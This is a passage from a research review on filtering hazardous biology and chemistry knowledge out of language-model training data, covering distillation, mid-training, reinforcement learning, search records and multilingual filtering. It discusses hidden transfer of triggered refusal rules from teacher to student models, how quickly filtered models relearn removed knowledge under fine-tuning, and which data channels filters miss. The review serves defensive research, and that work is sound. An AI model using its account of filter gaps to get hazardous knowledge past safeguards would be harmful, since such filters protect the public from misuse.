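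Hidden rules that apply only in special circumstances pass from teacher models to student models much less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' generated text refused no more often than untrained models, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary requests refused in up to 85.5% of cases. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a triggered rule through generated text, but they needed 4.5 million number sequences and a different type of teacher, compared with 90,000 sequences for probability matching.

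| What the teacher had | Result from generated text | Result from probabilities | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary function (teacher's R² 0.92) | R² 0.00 | R² 0.38 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Refusal after a trigger (4-billion-parameter Gemma student) | 1.5% | 85.5% | Mansurov and colleagues |
| Willingness to accept harm (gap between two Qwen students) | 27.7 points | 7.4 points | Tang and Yen |

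In the first two rows, probabilities transferred much more than sampled tokens did, as expected, because a sampled token is a single draw from those probabilities. The last row is not a fair comparison, because the two runs used different questions and the student models wrote their own text in the second.

### What "benchmark-associated knowledge" means

Mansurov and colleagues also report that "benchmark-associated knowledge" passes from teacher to student models even through lists of numbers. This is their most important claim for hazard filters, and it would be alarming if that knowledge included facts about chemistry and biology.

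They use the term for whatever makes a model score higher on a test after its teacher trained on that test's data, and they warn against treating all such gains as the same kind of leakage. For one of their two tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, the teacher trained on a collection that includes the 198 test questions, so a gain could come from leaked answers. For the other, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, the teacher trained on separate questions, so a gain can't come from leaked answers and might only reflect a better way of handling multiple-choice questions.

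The GPQA evidence is weak. A 600-million-parameter Qwen student scored 26.3% before training, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 29.8% after training on number lists from a teacher trained on GPQA, and 28.3% after training on lists from a teacher that had never trained on it. That 1.5-point difference is three questions out of 198, far too few to rule out chance. Training on ordinary written answers gave a larger gain over the same control, about 5 points, or ten questions.

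On ARC-Challenge, the same student gained 6.3 points from number lists, while its control lost 2.6 points. The effect looks real, but each condition had only one training run. Neither Gemma student gained more than 0.2 points from number lists. The researchers suggest that Gemma already scored too high to improve. That is plausible for the larger student, which started at 89%, but less plausible for the smaller one, which started at 78%, well below its teacher's 89%.

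The result suggests that something useful for answering test questions can sometimes pass through unrelated text. It doesn't show that the student model learned the facts behind the answers.

### Whether a body of facts could pass unseen

A model can come to prefer owls without learning anything new about them, whereas knowing virology requires learning thousands of facts. The findings on divergence tokens and embedding coordinates fit the view that hidden transfer carries a few broad adjustments, which would be enough to produce a preference or a habit but far too few to teach the facts of a subject like virology. The arbitrary function is the closest that the language-model experiments come to detailed new knowledge. It had only 420 parameters, yet none of it transferred through generated text and less than half through probabilities.

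Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) make the best argument on the other side in *Dataset distillation for memorized data*. They trained teacher models on random data, so that a teacher could get the answers right only by memorising them, and then trained student models on the teachers' probabilities for part of the data. The students did better than chance on items that the teachers had memorised but the students had never seen, and in some cases got all of them right. A student with enough of the teacher's probabilities could reconstruct how the teacher responds to every possible input, including the memorised items.

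This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, although the two seem to conflict. In both, the student learned to behave like the teacher. A student could learn the memorised items because they were part of the teacher's behaviour, but not the suppressed Korean, which remained only in the teacher's parameters. For hazardous knowledge, it is still unknown whether a large language model's probabilities on permitted text reveal enough about its behaviour on hazardous text. A large model responds to far more kinds of input than those small random tasks allow, so the amount of data needed could be enormous, but nobody has measured it.

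The condition that teacher and student share a starting point also limits the danger. If a teacher trained on unfiltered data has the same base model as the student, the student's base is usually unfiltered too, so there is no filtering to undermine. The danger arises when a developer takes a filtered base model, continues training one copy on unfiltered science to make a specialist, and distils that specialist into the final model. This is plausible, since Lambert describes pipelines in which separate groups build expert models that all teach one student, which learns to match their probabilities on text it generates itself. Such a student would have the same starting point as its teacher and receive its probabilities, the two conditions under which hidden transfer has been strongest.

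An experiment with medicine as the proxy domain could settle much of this. A researcher would fine-tune a copy of a medically filtered model on several thousand invented medical facts, have the copy write text on other subjects, and remove anything medical from that text. The researcher would then distil the copy into the original model, once using the generated text and once using the copy's output probabilities, and test how many of the invented facts the model had learned each time. None of the studies above did this.

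### Using a teacher safely

Until someone runs that experiment, it is reasonable to treat open transfer as the main risk and hidden transfer of detailed knowledge as possible but unproven. Hidden transfer of behaviour is better established, but hazard filters are not meant to stop it.

The simplest protection is to use a teacher model whose training data went through the same filter, but a developer using another company's model usually can't check this. The next best protection is to run the filter on every prompt and answer, and to measure its recall on a labelled sample of the teacher's text instead of relying on recall measured on web pages. If the teacher was trained on unfiltered data, training the student on the teacher's generated text is safer than training it to match the teacher's probabilities, because the filter can check everything the student learns to predict. If the developer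 needs the probabilities, unlearning in the teacher before distillation and deleting flagged tokens from its predictions should both help.

Testing the student on WMDP before and after distillation is also worthwhile, but the score can rise because distillation improves general ability and test-taking. The clean-teacher control in Mansurov and colleagues' study offers a way to separate this effect from the transfer of hazardous knowledge. A second student, distilled on the same prompts from a teacher without that knowledge, shows how much the score would have risen anyway.

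## Data added after pretraining

A developer can filter the main pretraining corpus well and still train the model on a lot of unfiltered text afterwards. Mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each use their own data. Other teams often assemble this data, so it goes through the pretraining team's filter only if someone arranges that.

Later data also has a much higher share of science. It might include hard biology exam questions, answers written by paid specialists, licensed journals, and conversations in which users pasted in papers they were working on. These collections are much smaller than a web crawl, but a model may train on them several times.

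Expert-written answers are also expensive, which discourages filtering. Suppose a company pays virologists to write 10,000 answers and then runs the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist over them. Nearly every answer would contain at least two listed terms, so the filter would discard most of the answers the company had paid for. Losing a few million harmless web pages matters much less to a developer.

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle to find good data, partly because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, according to an estimate they cite. A developer who licenses journals and hires specialists removes that obstacle by paying for good data.

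Records of tool use are a newer source. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes training a model to search without paying for live searches. The researchers saved the queries and results from their earlier work, then answered each new query during training with the most similar saved result. Such records can pass from one project to the next without anyone thinking of them as a text corpus that needs filtering.

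### Strong and weak filters in mid-training

The best evidence on filtering a later stage comes from the two main filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which differed only in how O'Brien and colleagues filtered the 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The strong filter (the blocklist alone) removed 9.36% of the documents, and the weak filter (the blocklist plus the classifier) removed 4.96%. The mix had about 89 million documents, so the weak filter kept roughly 3.9 million that the strong one removed.

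Academic papers, Wikipedia and three small science collections supplied 30% of the tokens in this mix. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than there was in the mix they based it on, because they wanted an unfiltered model that did well on WMDP-Bio.

The extra 3.9 million documents made no clear difference to hazardous knowledge. The weakly filtered model scored 1.4 points lower than the strongly filtered one on the harder multiple-choice questions and 2.3 points higher on the cloze questions. With about a thousand questions in each test, sampling error alone is around three points either way.

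The strong filter seems to lower scores on the full WMDP-Bio test by about a point more than the weak filter, but that difference comes from the 405 easily guessed questions that the harder version of the test leaves out. On those questions, the strongly filtered model scored 49.1% and the weakly filtered one 56.8%. The gap could reflect skill at spotting the likely option more than knowledge of biology.

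The weakly filtered model averaged 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for the strongly filtered model and 56.1% for the unfiltered one. In this experiment, a second review by the classifier kept millions of technical documents without measurably reducing safety.

Both filtered models also resisted retraining on hazard-related papers. The comparison supports only this broad claim, because O'Brien and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no separate numbers for the strong and weak filters.

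None of this shows what happens when a developer filters the pretraining data but not the mid-training data, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the mid-training mix for every model whose pretraining data they had filtered. A researcher could test this with fairly little compute by taking the team's released copy of the strongly filtered model from just before mid-training and continuing to train it on the unfiltered mix. Based on the team's figure for a whole training run, this would take about 1,400 hours on one high-end GPU.

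### What the 300-million-token test suggests about mid-training

Until someone runs that experiment, the retraining test gives a rough sense of scale. The filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers, equal to 0.6% of the mid-training mix. Those tokens came from two passes over the same papers, so the distinct text amounts to about 0.3%.

On a simple reading, a mid-training mix could contain 0.6% hazardous text without undoing the pretraining filter. A filter with 98% recall would let that much through only if hazardous text made up 30% of the mix before filtering, which is implausible. An unfiltered source could supply that much far more easily. The mix included 11.45 billion tokens of academic papers, which would supply the full 0.6% (305 million tokens) if 2.7% of their text were hazardous.

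The simple reading has several problems, the plainest being that the retraining raised the filtered models' WMDP scores too, as O'Brien and colleagues report. Those scores merely stayed below the unfiltered model's. The conditions were also quite different from mid-training:

| | Retraining test | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 305 million | 50 billion |
| Updates to the model | 10,000 | 11,921 |
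| Tokens in each update | about 30,000 | 4.2 million |
| Hazard-related tokens in each update | about 30,000 | about 26,000, if the mix contained 305 million |
| Learning rate (the size of each step) | 0.00002 | up to 0.0003, falling to zero |

The number of updates and the number of hazard-related tokens in each would be surprisingly similar, but the rest of each batch would differ. In the retraining test, every token pushed the model towards the subject. In mid-training, each update would average the hazard-related tokens with about 160 times as much other text, which weakens their influence, but the learning rate starts 15 times higher, which strengthens it. There is no simple way to work out which effect is larger. The content of the other text may matter too, since a mix rich in ordinary biology could help a model learn from the hazardous part.

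The retraining papers also matched the test unusually closely, because they include papers from which the WMDP team wrote its questions. Hazardous documents that reached a mid-training mix by accident would match the questions less closely, so the same number of tokens would probably raise the score less.

The order of training data also matters. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resist tampering. They found that a much smaller model tended to relearn a task faster if the data for that task had come later in its original training. If that holds for larger models, a hazardous document does more harm in mid-training than early in pretraining.

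Another study, *DETER*, found far less resistance. Using medicine as the proxy domain, the researchers removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, from a set of web text and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on unseen papers. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, or roughly ten full-length papers.

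That is 3,000 times less than the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. Part of the difference must come from the measure, a model's loss on medical papers, which falls as soon as the model picks up their stock phrases and layout. This takes much less text than learning enough to answer questions. *DETER* also used whichever learning rate worked fastest against each model.

The measure can't explain the whole difference, though, because Shilov and colleagues also used loss, and their weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million biology tokens to catch up. The two studies used different models, filters and text, and nobody has worked out which of these matters most.

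One pair of models withstood 300 million tokens of unfiltered data on one test, but on another measure a filter's effect disappeared after a handful of papers, so 300 million tokens is not a safe allowance. The *DETER* team made relearning slower by training the model, at intervals during pretraining, to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as without this training. The team tested this against deliberate fine-tuning, not against small amounts of medical text scattered through a later dataset.

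### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning data has nothing to do with weapons, and fine-tuning on text unrelated to the filtered knowledge does not seem to bring that knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their retraining test with the Wikipedia articles that had quickly undone circuit breaking, and the filtered models' WMDP scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge the model still has, while a filtered model has much less to recover.

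The effect of related data is harder to judge. Training on papers rewritten to contain false science often raised the filtered models' scores, and so did practice on multiple-choice questions. A developer who fine-tunes a filtered model on ordinary biology may therefore see its WMDP score rise even though the model has learned nothing hazardous.

Accurate biology text might do more than that, because it could supply the background needed to use a few facts the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues had 66,360 general biology papers that would have suited such a test, but they used only Wikipedia articles for their harmless fine-tuning. Running the test with those papers, and scoring the model on both cloze and multiple-choice questions, would help separate better guessing from real knowledge.

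Models can absorb new facts after pretraining if the data states them, as Xiang and colleagues found with their fictional authors. Such fine-tuning data is direct and repetitive, so it teaches isolated facts efficiently.

What a model learns this way doesn't seem to generalize far. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on up to 10,000 factual questions and answers, then tested them on different facts. On a widely used set of real Google queries, one model got slightly worse and the other two gained two to three points. The models quickly fitted their training questions but didn't get much better at others.

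Ten thousand expert answers may teach a model roughly what those answers say rather than the whole field, which is mildly reassuring for hazard filtering. But expert-written answers often contain practical details that textbooks leave out, so the facts they teach could be the ones that matter most.

### Recall and new knowledge in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so it is less obvious how it could learn a fact it never knew. Two recent studies suggest that most of the factual improvement comes from drawing out knowledge the model already had.

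Yang and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, telling them to answer without reasoning and rewarding each attempt only for being right or wrong. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. On the Google questions, Qwen improved from 21.4% to 34.1%, Llama from 30.2% to 46.4%, and OLMo from 22.8% to 36.9%. The average gain across three question sets was about 27% of the starting score.

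Each model answered each question 128 times before training, to measure how close it already was to the right answer. When the right answer had come up 9 to 16 times, the trained model gave it as its main answer in about 52% of cases, compared with only 6–13% when it had never come up. Given 256 tries, the original models could usually find the same answers as the trained ones, so training had mostly made answers they could already produce more likely.

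The models started at around 4–5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and did not improve, because they gave almost no right answers to reward.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, more carefully separated recall of pretraining facts from exposure to them in later training. They trained models on questions about pairs of names and answers that never appeared together in large text corpora. They then tested them on facts that appeared often in the corpora but that the models had got wrong every time. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 10.1% of the test questions and a 30-billion-parameter model 7.05%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions achieved less than 1%. The training questions shared no facts with the test and covered different relations, so the models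 must have recalled the answers from pretraining. However, a search of public corpora can't establish exactly what a commercial model trained on.

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods and found that the most important factor was whether the model kept generating new answers as it improved. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.4% when it trained once on its own correct answers. It reached 9.6%, nearly as good as full reinforcement learning, when it kept generating new answers and training on the correct ones.

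These results matter for hazard filters because a filter that misses a few documents may leave a model with faint knowledge of a subject, too weak to appear when an evaluator asks each question once. Reinforcement learning on other questions could then make that knowledge usable and raise the model's WMDP score, even though the new data contained nothing hazardous. The leak would have happened in pretraining but gone unnoticed until later.

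A developer can look for this before reinforcement learning begins by having the model answer each open-ended question many times. Multiple-choice questions won't work because a model that guesses will soon pick the right option by chance. Even with open-ended questions, the 6–13% recovered by Yang and colleagues shows that 128 failures don't prove a fact is absent.

Better prompting is another way to check whether later training added knowledge. On a test of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. When Zhang and colleagues told both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes before answering, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%. More than two-thirds of the original gap had come from how the models retrieved what they had learned. If careful prompting of a filtered model before reinforcement learning matches its score afterward, the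 reinforcement learning probably taught it little.

### How new content enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can still teach a model new facts, because the data used alongside the model's attempts contains them. In the simplest case, a developer has specialists write full solutions and trains the model on them before or alongside the scored attempts. The model learns from these solutions as it would from any other text. *SAGE* (2026) points out that complete examples of good searches are expensive to collect, and that scoring only the final answer avoids the need for them. This method still requires many good questions with correct answers.

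Those reference answers are less visible to the model. In *VerlTool* (2025), an attempt at a factual question scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't, so the model never trains on the reference text itself. But the score still gives away information. If the model has a probability p of guessing right on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

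P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In reinforcement learning, a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. The reward for a correct guess makes it more likely to choose that option again, although nobody showed it the answer. If the model would get an open question right once in 10,000 tries, a thousand attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions can therefore teach a model facts it didn't know, while open questions mostly strengthen answers it could already reach.

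Yang and colleagues found that rewards rose steadily even on training questions that the model had failed 128 times in a row. They interpret this as the model learning to recall knowledge it already had, and the improvement on other questions supports this interpretation. On the training questions, however, recalling a fact and guessing it by luck would look the same. A hazard filter should therefore check each question together with its reference answer, because the pair states a fact even when neither does alone.

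Of the data added after pretraining, search results contain the most text. When a model learns to use a search engine, the record of each attempt contains its reasoning, queries, retrieved documents and answer. If the training update covered the whole record, the model would learn to predict the documents, much as it does in pretraining. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *Search-R1* (2025) both exclude the retrieved text from the update. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses the same kind of loss masking, but the two search papers use it to make training work better. In *Search-R1*, masking made training more stable and improved the results. According to *SSRL* (2025), it helps even when the model writes the "search results" itself. Developers of search agents therefore have a good reason to mask retrieved text even if they aren't concerned about hazards.

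Masking doesn't cover what the model writes about a document. *R-Search* (2025) describes a system that masks the retrieved documents but has the model restate the relevant evidence in its own words, then trains on that evidence so that the model makes better use of outside knowledge. Suppose a model whose pretraining data was filtered for medical content looks up a drug, writes that its half-life is six hours, and earns a reward for the right answer. The update makes the model more likely to write that sentence, and the half-life may end up in its parameters.

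Training may also teach the model nothing about the drug. The model wrote the sentence with the document in front of it, so it could be learning only to copy figures accurately. The published evidence doesn't settle this. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning with search, a model answered substantially more questions correctly without searching. The researchers attribute this to better recall of what the model already knew, which fits the findings of Yang and Zhang and their colleagues, but the comparison in *MMSearch-R1* doesn't rule out that the model learned facts from search results.

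Current search agents know a lot without searching. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers gave agents questions from benchmarks meant to require searching, but switched off every tool. Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0 on a Chinese benchmark, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 on an English one, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4. The knowledge could have come from pretraining, search records, or copies of the questions themselves, and the researchers caution that answering without tools doesn't prove memorisation.

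An experiment with invented facts would show more clearly whether a filtered model retains what it reads through a search tool during training. A researcher could write a few thousand medical facts that are true of no real drug, put them only in the documents that the tool returns, and train the model to answer questions about them. If the model then answered better than chance with the tool switched off, it must have learned the facts in training. Training once with the model's own summaries masked and once with them unmasked would show how much the summaries contribute. The experiment would also need some facts that appear in the documents but in none of the questions, to separate what the model learned by reading from what it learned from the rewards.

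How much of the retrieved text a developer can check beforehand depends on the search tool. *VerlTool* uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which a developer could filter once before training. A live search engine returns pages that nobody has screened, so the filter would have to check each result as it arrives. The stored records need the same check before reuse, because the pages become ordinary training data if another team fine-tunes a model on those records without masking the retrieved text.

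## Applying one filtering standard to every kind of data

A developer who acted on everything above would have a blocklist for English web pages, separate thresholds for Russian and Japanese, a role classifier for code, and experts checking figures. Different teams would probably run these checks, so one might delete a laboratory protocol while another left the same protocol in the training data in a different form.

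A filter is consistent if it makes the same decision about the same content, whatever the language, format, source or stage of training. In practice, two versions have the same content if an expert who read both would give them the same label under the written policy. A translation that garbles every quantity does not have the same content as the original, and neither does a summary that keeps only the conclusions.

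A developer can apply one standard consistently and still make exceptions, as long as it writes them down. Refusal training, for example, pairs hazardous questions with polite refusals, and a filter that treated these pairs like web pages would delete them. The developer can exempt the questions, because the model usually isn't trained to predict them, and still filter the answers. A consistent filter can also be inaccurate, for instance if it misses the same papers in every language.

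### Why the same threshold gives different recall

The obvious approach is to run one classifier with one threshold on all the data. Suppose the classifier scores each page, and within each kind of data the scores of harmless and hazardous pages follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer removes every page that scores above 2.

| Channel | Average score, harmless | Average score, hazardous | Recall at a threshold of 2 | Harmless pages removed at 2 | Threshold for 97.7% recall | Harmless pages removed at that threshold |
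|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 0 | 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2 | 2.3% |
| A second language | −1 | 3 | 84.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 2.3% |
| Old scans | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 0 | 50% |

In the second language, the classifier scores every page one point lower than in English but separates hazardous pages from harmless ones just as well. Lowering the threshold by one point restores full recall without removing a larger share of harmless pages than in English. On the scans, the scores of hazardous and harmless pages overlap, so matching the English recall means deleting half of all harmless scans. A developer needs labelled pages from each kind of data to tell which problem it has.

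Equal recall isn't always worth the data a developer must delete to get it. If the scans contain a few hundred hazardous pages and the English corpus contains a million, tightening the English filter slightly will keep out much more hazardous material than deleting half the scans. It is reasonable to apply one policy everywhere and let recall differ between channels, as long as somebody has measured the difference and decided to accept it.

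### Ways to make filtering more consistent, and what they cost

A developer could convert everything into English text before filtering. It would then need only one classifier and one threshold, but errors in translation or transcription would carry over into the filtering. Conversion also takes a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. By the EPFL team's figures, translating a web page takes roughly twenty times as much processor time as that filter spent on each document.

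Translating only the pages that a simple first-stage filter flags would take far less compute than translating everything, but only a change to the first stage can raise recall. If a developer put an excellent multilingual classifier behind the English blocklist from *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier would never receive most of the hazardous Russian papers.

Without the first stage, filtering would still take little compute compared with training. The second-stage classifier processed about a twelfth of the documents and used 0.83% of the compute used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Processing every document would therefore take around 10%, or less if flagged documents are longer than average. Training a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute per token, but the filter's compute stays the same, so its share would fall to about 1%.

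A single multilingual classifier avoids translation. Some quality filters transfer between languages, and *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) describes a safety filter that screens fine-tuning data in 18 languages using the model's own internal activations. The method uses one layer that responds to harmful requests in all the languages. It averages that layer's activations over 800 safe and 800 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from each language, then scores new examples by whether they are closer to the safe average or the unsafe one.

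That takes 28,800 labelled pairs, which is manageable for general harmfulness but expensive if each label needs a virologist. The method also looks for examples that weaken a model's refusals, so it may miss an accurate protocol that doesn't resemble them. The researchers kept only the best-scoring 20% of the data, which is practical in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

Classifiers that cover several kinds of media can be trained on only a few types of harm and a single language. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an image safety classifier whose synthetic training images covered three types of harm (dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content), with text in English only.

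Building a separate classifier for each channel gives the best fit, and developers of multilingual models already adapt simpler filters this way. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model whose developers translated the keywords in its filters and adjusted the limits on word ratios. Its profanity rule uses the share of profane words in a document, so a single one doesn't exclude a whole page. But ten languages in four formats make forty combinations, and if each needs 1,000 labelled documents, experts have to read 40,000. Classifiers trained on labels from different people will also tend to apply slightly different policies.

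When recall in a channel is unknown, the developer can be stricter there. One way is to lower the threshold, although the scans in the example show how much harmless text that can remove. Another is to combine two classifiers. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmful content with both a language model and a small embedding classifier, and used the higher score because they wanted high recall. If one classifier catches 90% of the hazardous pages, the other catches 80%, and their errors are independent, together they catch 98%. But errors often aren't independent. Two classifiers trained on English examples may well miss the same Korean pages.

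OpenAI took a blunter approach with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. In addition to filtering, it cut several biology-related pretraining datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Halving a dataset removes half of the hazardous text that the filter missed, even if nobody knows how much that was, but it also removes half of the harmless biology.

The strictest option is to drop sources that nobody can check. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and blocked some of them entirely because their content was unsafe, unwanted or badly machine-translated. Reading 300 domain names takes a person an afternoon or so, far less time than labelling pages. But blocking whole domains doesn't work for a site that mixes useful and hazardous material.

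For synthetic text, the developer should also record which model wrote each document, so that if a model turns out to have been trained on unfiltered data, its outputs can be found and filtered again. The record should include the filter's score and the exact version of the text that was checked. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes a similar method for a corpus of 1.4 billion text pairs for search models. The team stored each quality score next to the data and applied the threshold only at training time, so anyone can change the threshold without rerunning the pipeline. The team also published the whole scored corpus. A developer of hazard filters should not do this, because a list of documents ranked by hazard would help people who want to misuse them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered-out data for much the same reason.

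### Testing the same documents in every form

The comparison suggested earlier for scanned papers can cover every channel at once. A developer converts each labelled medical paper into every form found in the corpus, such as a translation, a scan, a notebook, a JSON record or a language model's rewrite as questions and answers, and runs all the versions through the filter. The test should use the whole pipeline, including text extraction, language detection and chunking, because any of these steps can lose a page. It should also include harmless documents on neighbouring subjects, converted into the same forms, to show how many the filter removes by mistake.

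Suppose the filter catches 980 of 1,000 medical papers in English and 900 of their Korean translations. Because the papers are the same, the developer can count how many the filter catches in only one language.

| | Caught in Korean | Missed in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 890 | 90 |
| Missed in English | 10 | 10 |

If b papers are caught only in English and c only in Korean, out of n papers in total, the gap in recall and its standard error are

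gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1, so a thousand papers are plenty to detect it.

If every paper is on the web in both languages, the filter keeps a paper's content out of training only when it catches both copies. The table shows that it does this for 890 papers, or 89% of the content, which is less than its recall in either language. Each additional form in which a paper circulates can lower that share further, and a developer who measured recall only by channel would not notice.

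A developer can also use the same documents to test whether later datasets go through the filter at all. The developer can add a few hundred marked medical papers to each new dataset, including the expert answers, the teacher's outputs and the stored search records, and count how many remain just before training. If nearly all of them remain, the dataset probably skipped the filter, and adjusting the threshold will not help.

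### What made-up test documents miss

Converted test documents differ from a channel's real documents in ways that tend to make the filter look more effective than it is. A Korean translation of an English paper covers a subject that English-speaking researchers chose to study, and the translator may well use the same terms the developer used when translating the blocklist. Korean scientists write about other problems, use their own abbreviations and publish in other formats. The test therefore measures how well the filter works when only the language changes, but in the real corpus the subject matter changes too.

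Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment on tolerating errors has a similar weakness, because all the Spanish came from one set of translated stories. Chen and colleagues also misjudged which classifier would work best on real web pages because they tested on model-written documents.

Real documents that exist in two forms are better test material. Some journals publish every article in two languages, and many papers exist as both web pages and PDFs. These documents will still be atypical, since a journal that pays for translation is probably more international than most.

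A developer can also estimate recall on a channel's real documents without labelling a huge sample, by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two filters built in different ways, such as a blocklist and a classifier, run over the same Korean corpus, and experts label only what they flag. If the filters find A and B truly hazardous documents, and M of these are the same, the total number is about

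N ≈ A × B / M

If one filter finds 400 items and the other finds 300, with 240 in common, the estimated total N is about 500. Together the filters find 460, a combined recall of about 92%. The formula assumes that the filters' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same items, the true total is higher and recall is lower, so 92% is best read as an upper limit.

Even then, experts need to label random samples of what the filter kept, because the other checks can't find a kind of hazardous document that nobody had thought of.

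### What developers disclose about coverage

Developers have published very little about which languages, formats and training stages their hazard filters cover. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says it pretrained the models on text only, with a focus on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It filtered this data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o.

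Text-only data rules out leakage through images, and reusing a filter keeps the standard the same from one model to the next. But a filter's recall also depends on the data, and a corpus weighted towards science and code differs from an ordinary web crawl. OpenAI states the filter's subject and origin, but not the languages it covers, its threshold or its recall.

Google's Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2026, was pretrained on far more kinds of data, including web pages in over 140 languages, code, images and audio, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. The card describes filtering for child sexual abuse material at several stages, for personal and other sensitive data, and for "content quality and safety". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe utterances, and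 separately removing unsafe or toxic outputs from the post-training data. Neither description mentions weapons-relevant science or specifies which languages the filters cover.

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Google released one for Gemma 4 in July 2026. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google says that filtering "may also involve" removing harmful content in "text, and other modalities", and gives pornographic, violent and abusive material as examples. Its list of training data includes video, which the technical report's list omits. Google also names the Gemini 3 models as a source of synthetic data and says it may have used fine-tuned internal models as well. This is more than most developers reveal about which models generated their synthetic text, but it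 doesn't show whether those models' own training data went through a hazard filter.

AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an independent assessment, graded the summary C for both transparency and usefulness, mostly because Google gave general descriptions where the form calls for details. Better answers might still not have shown which kinds of data Google's filters covered. The form, from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is meant as a "common minimal baseline" and has sections on copyright and on removing illegal content. A virology paper is usually legal, so a developer could mention a hazard filter only under "other information", an optional box that Google left empty. Developers have to update these summaries every six months, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the box would be a convenient place to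 report filter coverage by channel.

A lack of disclosure doesn't show that the filters are narrow. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies could well be doing this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it because of competition and copyright concerns. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in their study that no company that reported filtering had described its methods, how much data it removed or how much the filter changed the model's abilities. The Apertus report is an exception on coverage because it lists the nine languages its filter covers, but that filter targets toxicity rather than hazardous knowledge.

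Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset release come with a "data safety report card" listing its safety scores and the frequency of each category of harmful text. A version for hazard filters could list recall, the size of the test sample and the share of data removed, with a row for each major language, format and training stage. Publishing it would let outsiders judge a filter without revealing any hazardous document. Attackers might also learn from it which channels are weakest, so a developer may prefer to share the details only with auditors.

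### Better filters or training that tolerates errors

Researchers disagree about what to do with the remaining errors. O'Brien and colleagues expect that improving their filters' accuracy is "a tractable engineering problem" and not an inherent limitation of data filtering. They say this in one sentence of their limitations section, right after acknowledging that their filters remove a lot of data, so the claim is mainly about precision, while leakage depends on recall.

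O'Brien and colleagues are optimistic because they assume that hazardous knowledge comes from a small, recognisable subset of documents, so better labels and larger classifiers will keep finding more of it. There is decent evidence for this in English, where a filter made from a word list and a small classifier reduced their models to chance on the cloze questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* adds that filtering works without perfect labels. For most other channels, no one has measured how accurate the filters are. Engineering also can't settle what the policy should say about dual-use text, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues set aside. When experts disagree about how to classify a paper, their disagreement limits how accurate any filter can be.

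Shilov and colleagues argue that some filtering errors are unavoidable because good labels are expensive at the scale of a pretraining corpus, harmless documents can contain hazardous passages, and many ideas have both harmful and beneficial uses. Since a small absolute amount of text can affect even a large model, they conclude that a developer who relies on filtering must either let some hazardous content through or delete useful data. They prefer training methods such as SGTM, which confines what the model learns from missed text to parameters that can be removed.

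They cite the hazardous biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues as achieving only 44% precision at 98% recall, but those figures are for the blocklist, the cruder first stage. This weakens the example, although their wider argument doesn't depend on it and is supported by the lack of labels in most languages.

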